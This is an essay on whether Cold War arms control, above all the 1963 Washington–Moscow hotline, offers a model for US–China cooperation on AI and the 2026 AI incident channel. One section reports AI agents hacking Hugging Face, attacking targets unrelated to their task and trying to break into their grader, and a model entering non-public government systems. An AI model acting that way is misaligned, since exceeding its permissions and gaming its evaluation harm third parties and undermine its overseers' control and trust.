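# Cold War arms control as a precedent for competing and cooperating with China on AI

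## The argument from the Cold War and who makes it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after the Second World War and ended in 1991. Each side built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but the two governments also negotiated about them. They opened a direct communication line between Washington and Moscow, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and capped some kinds of missile. Near the end of the Cold War, they let each other's inspectors watch other kinds being destroyed. Strategists call this kind of cooperation arms control.

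Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this record in a debate about the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field. They argue that Washington can try to stay ahead of Beijing in AI and still work with it against disasters that would hurt both. The American AI company Anthropic takes a related position in its 2026 proposal to hold a lead over China while negotiating with it. In most essays the argument takes up a paragraph or less. Spelled out, it has four steps:

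1. Two rivals can share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, however much else divides them.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union had such an interest and acted on it without ending their rivalry.
3. The United States and China share such an interest in AI, because some of its dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes human control, would not stop at a border.
4. So the United States and China can act on their shared interest while they go on competing.

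If "can" in the conclusion means only that rivalry does not by itself rule out cooperation, one well-documented Cold War agreement is enough to prove it. Most advocates also think that comparable agreements are within reach and that the old instruments are worth adapting. Those claims hold only if the conditions that allowed agreement in 1963 or 1972 have some counterpart today.

### What arms control means

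Arms control is usually defined as cooperation between rivals to avoid a war that neither side wants, keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the scope and violence of a war if one breaks out. The definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They held that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" but contains strong mutual interests in these three aims. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reprinted the definition in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009).

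This definition doesn't require a treaty, or even fewer weapons. A communication link counts as arms control, and so does an unspoken understanding to leave the other side's satellites alone. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, left open whether the level of armament would fall. Other definitions of the time were narrower. Robert Bowie's, which Krepon also reprinted, covered only agreements to regulate military capability. Donald Brennan proposed something closer to a test, that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policy by more than the risk the controls introduce.

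The idea was less obvious in 1961 than it seems now. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalled in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s, talking about common interests with Moscow was close to being "soft on Communism". Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin made the stronger claim that the common interest lay in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. They also treated arms control as part of national security policy, not an alternative to it. Today's calls to compete and cooperate at once draw on this second idea, which is why they often come from people who also want the United States to win.

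### The record from 1946 to 1991

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes at the United Nations that an international authority take over all atomic weapons (the Baruch Plan). The Soviet Union refuses. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1957 | Scientists from both blocs hold the first Pugwash conference. |
| 1962 | The Soviet Union places nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the superpowers come close to war. |
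| 1963 | Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ends their atmospheric tests. |
| 1968 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opens for signature. States without nuclear weapons pledge not to acquire them. |
| 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) begin, and with them détente, a decade of easier relations. |
| 1972 | The two sides sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limits defences against nuclear missiles, and SALT I, which freezes the number of missile launchers. Both also sign the Biological Weapons Convention. |
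| 1979 | SALT II sets equal ceilings on missiles and bombers. Soviet troops enter Afghanistan, and détente ends. |
| 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a whole class of missiles and brings in on-site inspection. |
| 1988 | American and Soviet teams measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites (the Joint Verification Experiment). |
| 1991 | The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cuts long-range arsenals. The Soviet Union dissolves. |

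The first arms control agreements came seventeen years after the Baruch Plan failed and shortly after the Cuban missile crisis. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union clearly shared an interest in avoiding war. Henry Kissinger, who ran much of the diplomacy of détente for President Richard Nixon, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison discuss this history in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They cite a 1962 US intelligence estimate that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million Americans.

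Some entries support the argument better than others. The deepest cuts came after 1985, under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and Jervis attributed the success of arms control then more to change inside the Soviet Union than to ingenuity or the balance of power. The rivalry was also winding down by then. The claim that rivals cooperated while they remained rivals therefore rests mainly on the more modest agreements of 1963 to 1979, which mostly capped or channelled the competition and left both arsenals in place.

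### Why rivalry does not rule out cooperation

An example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the first step of the argument precise. Suppose the United States and China can each restrain some dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. The first number in each cell of the table is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

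| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two countries are rivals in that each does better by racing alone than by holding back while the other races, but both do best when both hold back. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If China races, the United States gets 1 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it races too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these payoffs, restraint is the better bet for a country that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back.

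Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the story to explain how states with a common goal can fail to reach it. A hunter who merely suspects that another will chase a rabbit has reason to chase one first, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more suspicious.

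Exchanging the 4s and the 3s, so that a country gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, so trust no longer helps, because a country certain of the other's restraint would still race. Both countries race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3.

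Even then, repeated rounds can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose one side cheats and collects 4 once, after which the other side races in every later round and both get 2. If the cheat had kept the agreement, it would have earned 3 every round, so cheating leaves it ahead after one round, level after two and behind after three. The superpowers were in something like this position, because their forces took years to build and no single hidden missile could defeat them. The reasoning fails if one successful act of cheating decides the whole contest.

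Which of the two games applies depends on the value of a one-sided lead. If a technology gives the leader lasting and controllable dominance, the payoff from cheating exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint. If the technology may well injure its own builder, or the other side can soon copy its advantages, cheating has the lower payoff. The losses of the side that keeps its word also matter. Jervis pointed out that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other does, whereas one that a surprise could destroy must act on the first ambiguous sign. Early detection makes being cheated less damaging. If it raises the deceived side's payoff in the table from 1 to 1.5, the confidence a state needs in the other's restraint before restraining itself drops from one half to one third. Detection also shortens the time in which the cheat enjoys a lead.

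Writers who apply these games to AI disagree about which one fits. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), see a Stag Hunt, in which part of the reward for cooperating is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is a summary by Roussel and colleagues of their own analysis. They find that racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is not always the dominant strategy and that, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

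The most direct recent case for restraint is a two-part essay for the online forum Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, is the rational choice for each state. In the table's terms, this is true of a Stag Hunt but not of a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Even in a Stag Hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects restraint in return. Wagman (2026) makes this condition explicit in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also under constraint. Martin and Kelly address this gap in the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways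 open to verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are wrong about that, the game theory alone does not support their conclusion.

### Who cites the record, and for what

Kissinger and Allison draw on the widest range of episodes, from an informal US-Soviet understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance to the test ban, the NPT, the ABM Treaty, SALT, the INF Treaty and START. Their proposals for AI are more modest. They suggest a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents, then an advisory group of scientists from both countries modeled on Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments), and eventually an international agency. They dismiss calls to pause or abolish AI as repeats of nuclear-era proposals that failed because leading states would not give up sovereignty. They also concede that AI differs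 from nuclear weapons in important ways: private companies lead its development, its products are not countable objects, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades.

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese army, uses several of the same treaties for a different purpose. *US and China should learn from the Cold War* treats SALT, the ABM Treaty and START as confidence-building measures that came from professional contact between militaries that remained hostile. Zhou wants similar work on AI, cyber operations and space. He is not especially hopeful, because Washington and Moscow had clearly defined spheres of influence that kept their forces apart, while American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet in and over waters close to China. The two militaries have also long disagreed about whether to discuss safe distances or the American presence itself.

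Anthony De Luca-Baratta sees détente as a whole as the useful precedent. In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* (The National Interest, 2024), he notes that Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I in Moscow in 1972 while fighting a war against Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. He also cites the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, founded that year, where Western and Soviet researchers worked together. Some officials feared espionage, but the institute did no secret research and the problem never became serious. De Luca-Baratta wants a joint AI safety institute modeled on it. The comparison is attractive for published safety research, but much less so for anything a company or government would want to keep secret. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) applies the same period to US–China relations in general and stresses how quickly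 the thaw followed the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) put more weight on communication and verification. They cite the arms control agreements, the non-proliferation regime and the hotlines, and they suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for verifying commitments about computing power. They conclude that Washington should cooperate with China on catastrophic risks while competing for the lead, and their case does not depend on goodwill. They expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because export controls on chips can delay this but not prevent it.

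Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in Foreign Affairs in April, base their argument on one narrow episode, in which American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States and China should discuss how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and how to build safeguards, but withhold the specific tactics and findings that could help a rival. They say explicitly that this does not mean slowing innovation. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), sharing the same technology, electronic locks known as permissive action links, worked with the Soviet Union partly because the two sides had dealt with each other before, while the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. RAND's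 researchers also warn that AI safety techniques, unlike the locks, often have other uses.

These writers agree on the precedent but use it to support quite different things. An exchange about locks barely changes the military balance, whereas a limit on missiles freezes it, so someone could consistently accept Knight and Singer's proposal and reject any cap on AI development. On the Chinese side, Zhang Yue makes the general case without the Soviet example in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (November 2026), arguing that growing rivalry makes work on shared risks, including crisis communication, more important. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose arms control for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

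### How common the comparison is

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has become a small field of research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. US–Soviet arms control is therefore only part of what these works draw on. Hatz searched for works that use the analogy, so her count doesn't measure what share of all AI governance research uses it. Her impression is that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophic risk and international security.

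Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that most of the uses she found do not depend on close similarity. The nuclear case supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help describe a competition even where the facts differ. It also provides warnings, such as the lesson several authors draw from the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject a scheme that locks in one country's advantage. And it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed equally radical ones. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, uses the precedent largely in these ways. He borrows an older idea in which one power makes a voluntary conciliatory move and presses the others to reciprocate, and he thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first.

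This defends the analogy well in general, but it only partly defends the four-step argument. Large differences between the two cases can leave a concept or a warning intact, but they are more likely to undermine a claim that something worked once and can work again. There has also been only one Cold War to learn from.

Three doubts about AI bear most on the argument from the Cold War. The first is that AI has both civilian and military uses. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* explains that the same model that advances research can also help to cause lethal harm, with no line as clear as the one between a power station and a warhead. The second is that verification is weak, because each country can count the other's missiles by satellite but cannot assess an algorithm's abilities that way. The third is that the two countries have no agreed balance of power to preserve.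 In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official, finds that every past bilateral strategic agreement came either at overall parity or after one side had concluded that it could not win.

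## The 1963 hotline and the 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents

Two governments can warn each other about an accident without counting each other's weapons or agreeing on who is ahead. Of all the Cold War agreements, a communication link is therefore the least affected by the three doubts about AI, and it is the one the United States and China have begun to copy. In September 2026 they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people immediately compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone". The purpose is similar, but the 1963 link came with a route, equipment, operators and a duty to deliver messages, and Washington and Beijing have published almost no such details for the AI channel.

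### The slow messages of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet leaders negotiated largely through embassies and telegraph offices. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which was about 3,000 words long and first sketched a settlement. Before President John F. Kennedy had replied, Moscow sent a tougher message that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, because a public broadcast would reach Kennedy sooner than a private letter. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy gave its urgent cables to a telegraph messenger and could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI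 Incidents Hotline*).

Meanwhile, on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without an order from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace through a navigation error. Each leader had to guess whether the other side's act was intentional. The AI channel is supposed to deal with the same problem of acts that look deliberate from outside but that nobody in charge ordered.

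Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had both pressed for a direct line before the Cuban missile crisis, without success. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis, American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament conference in Geneva signed a short memorandum with a technical annex. It provided for a direct link "for use in time of emergency" and required each government to ensure that messages reached its head of government promptly. The link opened on 30 August.

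### How the link worked

The hotline carried text, not voice. It linked teletype machines in the Pentagon and Moscow, which printed at one end what an operator typed at the other. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated the messages it received. Text was slower than speech, but it gave leaders time to think, removed the risk of a live interpreter's mistake, and left both sides with an exact record.

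The two sides encrypted their messages with one-time tapes. A machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched paper tape, and a machine at the other end used an identical tape to reverse the operation. Nobody can break such a cipher as long as the tape is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered copies to the other capital through its own embassy. This suited two governments that spied on each other, because neither had to reveal the cipher machines it used for its own secrets.

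Operators tested the hotline every hour with harmless texts such as passages from literature. The cable occasionally failed, once because a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. Because of the tests, each side would notice a break within the hour and would not mistake a dead line for a refusal to answer.

### What passed over it

The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, the opening day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent a message saying he wanted to talk to President Lyndon Johnson. The American defence secretary later recalled that the Pentagon duty officer rang to ask him what to reply, and that he then learned the line ended at the Pentagon and would have to be extended to the White House. Hourly tests had kept the machines working for nearly four years, but the people around them had not rehearsed handling a real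 message.

Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most instructive is from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that aircraft from an American carrier were flying towards the area only to investigate, and asked him to pass this on. Kosygin informed the Egyptian president. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw American warplanes heading for Egypt might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Soviet commanders could also partly check the message by watching where the aircraft went. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten that the Soviet Union would take steps, possibly including military ones, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria, and the fighting stopped that day.

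The hotline was less successful in the October war of 1973. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used it to complain to Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire Washington and Moscow had just arranged, and Nixon replied over it. But the most dangerous message of the war bypassed the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and read out a letter in which Brezhnev warned that he might act alone if the Americans would not join him in sending troops. Nixon, by then deep in the Watergate scandal, was by most accounts asleep. Kissinger and a few other officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide and replied in the president's name. A fast link helps little when a leader is not available to read the message, and the two governments did not always use the link when it mattered most.

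Ruhl counts the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the later crises in which the hotline was used. President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and the troops stayed. Neither side had misunderstood the other, so there was nothing to clarify. Ruhl also concedes that hotlines are hard to assess, because most of the messages are classified and nobody can rerun a crisis without the link. The *Liberty* exchange is good evidence that a hotline can prevent one particular misreading, but weaker evidence that the hotline prevented a war.

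### What the hotline required

The memorandum did not define an emergency, and the hotline worked for eight years without written thresholds. But both governments would have recognised the same events as dangerous, since after the Cuban missile crisis each knew that the worst outcome was a nuclear war started by mistake. They wrote more precise rules only in 1971, in the Accidents Measures Agreement. It requires each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. It also covers signs of interference with early-warning systems and some planned missile launches.

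The hotline also needed operators on duty at all hours in each capital, translators, and someone with the authority to wake the leader. The leader, in turn, had to control the forces being discussed. Johnson could speak for the carrier aircraft because he commanded them.

The hotline did not require trust, parity or inspection, so rival governments can run one even when they have none of these. Each side assumed that the other might lie, and they used the tapes because each assumed that the other would steal a cipher if it could. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The memorandum limited no weapons, so there was nothing to inspect. The missile and test treaties depended on at least one of these conditions, as later Cold War negotiators found.

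### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of AI. Their governments held the first such talks in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised the misuse of AI, the Chinese side objected to US technology restrictions, and the talks produced no joint statement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, complains in *AI Dialogue with China* that Beijing sent diplomats with no technical background, which it says greatly limited the substance of the talks.

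In November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and includes no way to verify compliance, but it was the first restriction on the use of AI that the two leaders had agreed on.

AI then dropped down the agenda. When President Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they settled a trade dispute. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) leads with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American semiconductor firms. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

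The decisive talks took place on 20 September 2026 at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier for the economy, He Lifeng. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks went ahead even though, as Lim and Kok report, three US agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies less than two weeks earlier of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

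China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The superpowers negotiated the 1963 hotline at a disarmament conference in Geneva, whereas the AI channel has grown out of trade talks, under a finance minister and a vice premier who also handle tariffs. The link to trade gives the channel the attention of both leaders, which the Geneva delegations lacked, but it could also make the channel a bargaining chip if the trade truce breaks down.

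### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the White House's sentences on AI alongside those of the Chinese State Council.

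| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
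| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". But the White House also maintained that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which the Chinese text does not use. Two governments that cannot publish the same name for the technology will probably find it harder to write a common list of incidents. The difference in dates could also matter, because a meeting in October would satisfy the American wording but not the Chinese.

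The accounts agree on substance, and both give little detail. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as item seven, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would be separate from the channel, and neither government has explained which of the two an officer should use if, for example, an AI-guided drone went astray.

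Washington also limited the scope of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The November round and the Shenzhen summit

As of 5 December, there is no known public report that the November round took place or produced a result. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions, neither of which China's public summary lists. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds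 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count what their leaders said to each other in Shenzhen as the round.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific on American television the next day. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve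 humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

If that is right, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But Bessent gave two versions in one interview, one about "any military decisions" and one about major operations. Most of what armies now want AI for would fall under the first but not the second. The Chinese wording is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against the security risks of AI and says AI must always remain under human control. The two governments published a shared sentence after Lima but have not done so here, so the claim of a military agreement relies on Bessent's account.

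### If the agents had reached China

The channel would have to handle incidents like the one in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack, and that they tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that more capable agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic harm.

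Suppose some of the agents had also broken into the servers of a Chinese cloud company. This is plausible, since EconoTimes also reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June.

OpenAI should be the first to know, because it holds the logs. The US government would know only what the company told it, whereas in 1967 Johnson could ask his own navy. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the private sector's absence a key gap in the plan. An office in Washington would then have to decide that the event was serious enough to report. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, so the message might start there, though an agency that deals with cyberattacks would understand the logs better. On the Chinese side, the recipient could be the Commerce Ministry, the Foreign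 Ministry, the cyberspace regulator or the military, and each would read the message differently.

A useful message would include when the intrusion began, which network addresses the agents used, what OpenAI had asked them to do, and which agents the company had shut down and which were still running. It would also include the name of someone to call back and a statement that no American agency had ordered the intrusion.

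Chinese engineers could check part of this in minutes by looking for the listed addresses in the cloud company's records and seeing whether the traffic stops at the stated time. They could not check the claim that nobody ordered it, because an American intelligence agency that wanted to steal from a Chinese company under cover of an accident would send much the same apology.

Some invented numbers show how much such a message might reassure Beijing. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%, and Washington would send a bare apology after 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, after 60% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, the apology lowers Beijing's estimate only to 0.2 × 0.6 divided by (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%. Now suppose Washington also hands over a complete list of the agents' entry points, which lets China shut them all out. An attacker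 would be very reluctant to do that, so assume the chance is 5% after a deliberate attack and, since some officials would object to revealing so much, 60% after an accident. Beijing's estimate then falls from 20% to 0.01 divided by 0.49, or about 2%.

So a message between rivals can be convincing without trust, provided that the sender gives up something a liar would want to keep. A fast warning helps for the same reason, because a sender who meant harm would rarely report the incident before the other side noticed it. But a convincing message also exposes American technical details and an American company's mistakes to a competitor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Judging by the numbers, such messages would also be the least convincing.

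If China received a believable message, it could block the addresses, isolate the affected servers, ask for logs and hold back any retaliation while its engineers worked. Without one, it would see a coordinated intrusion from American computers in a year when Washington was accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American models and Beijing was rejecting the charge. Christopher LaRoche warned of this misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

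The reverse case is harder. If agents built on a freely downloadable Chinese model attacked an American hospital, Beijing might not know who was running them, and it could not promise to switch them off.

### Thresholds and staff

A rule that reserved the line for damaging incidents would have excluded the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed Amodei but did minimal damage. A rule that covered every cyberattack involving AI would be too broad. Bessent complains that attackers already use Chinese models, and a line that carried such complaints every day would not get a minister's urgent attention. The 1971 agreement suggests a threshold between the two. It applied to accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that could start a war. An AI version might cover any system that acts outside its developer's control and reaches the other country's networks or forces, regardless of the damage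 so far.

Ruhl has proposed a similar AI Incidents Measures Agreement, which could also include advance notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. Notice of training runs seems much less likely than notice of accidents, because a competitor would learn when to expect the next model, and a lead of a few months matters to both sides. In the Straits Times article by Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists more modest requirements: designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks the two countries need only admit that they share a vulnerability and can do so without first building strategic trust, and the history of the hotline supports his view. Unofficial meetings of scientists could draft the classification.

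The channel also needs people on duty, but neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. R Street objects that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety. This objection is weaker for an alert line than for standards, because the sender mostly needs authority and quick access to the president, though someone on duty must also be able to read a server log.

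Abiri points out that even a better-staffed incident channel would start to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next round to address what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### The calls that China did not take

Washington and Beijing already have at least two direct lines: a link between the capitals, set up in 1998, and a telephone link between the defence ministries, set up in 2008. Their record is poor. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

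The military link worked better in October 2020, when US officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly used it to assure his counterpart that none was coming. In that case China was worried and the Americans could offer reassurance. In 1999 and 2023 China was the injured or embarrassed party, and talking at once would have looked like letting the matter go. Chinese officials have also long suspected that such lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. On this reading, China stayed silent as a matter of policy, and adding another line would not change that.

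China might be somewhat less reluctant to use a crisis channel for AI. It has no reason to see a warning about runaway software as cover for American patrols, and it would often be the side wanting more information. Chinese leaders have also repeatedly and publicly asked for talks on AI risk, which they have seldom done for military encounters at sea. Still, an incident that embarrassed the Communist Party or began in a Chinese military laboratory would give China all its old reasons to stay silent.

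The 1963 link offers a partial remedy because it carried written messages to staffed terminals. Such messages arrive even when nobody would pick up a telephone, and the memorandum obliged the receiving government to bring them to its leader. In the example of the runaway agents, a list of addresses would be useful to Chinese engineers even if Beijing never replied. The United States and China could cheaply copy this design by using text, staffing the terminals permanently, requiring each side to deliver and acknowledge messages, and testing the link often enough to make a missing acknowledgement informative. These rules cannot force a leader to answer, but they would make it hard to claim that no message came.

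### Whether to sign anything

In an article written before the May 2026 summit and subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", R Street accepts the hotline as a precedent for communication in a crisis, "not for producing arms control treaties". This reading of the history is largely correct. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the hotline memorandum by less than seven weeks, but negotiators finished it in Moscow before the link opened, after years of talks on testing. Both agreements came out of the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, and neither caused the other.

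The advice against signing does not follow, because the hotline was itself a signed agreement. The two governments wrote down the route, the tapes, the languages and the duty to deliver messages so that operators would not have to improvise. R Street's historical warnings concern limits on battleships and biological weapons, where a party that cheated or withdrew gained an edge over those that complied. A government that breaks a promise to report accidents gains some secrecy, but the other side is no worse off than if the promise had never existed, unless it relied on those reports and took silence to mean that there had been no accident.

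In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan does not count the dialogue and the channel as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them or include verification. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. They would still be arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition. Lonergan's label has the practical advantage that nobody need expect the channel to slow AI development. She also writes that both governments have a reason to want the channel, since they compete over military AI but fear what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons. China wrote in a 2021 position paper that military AI could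 deepen strategic miscalculation.

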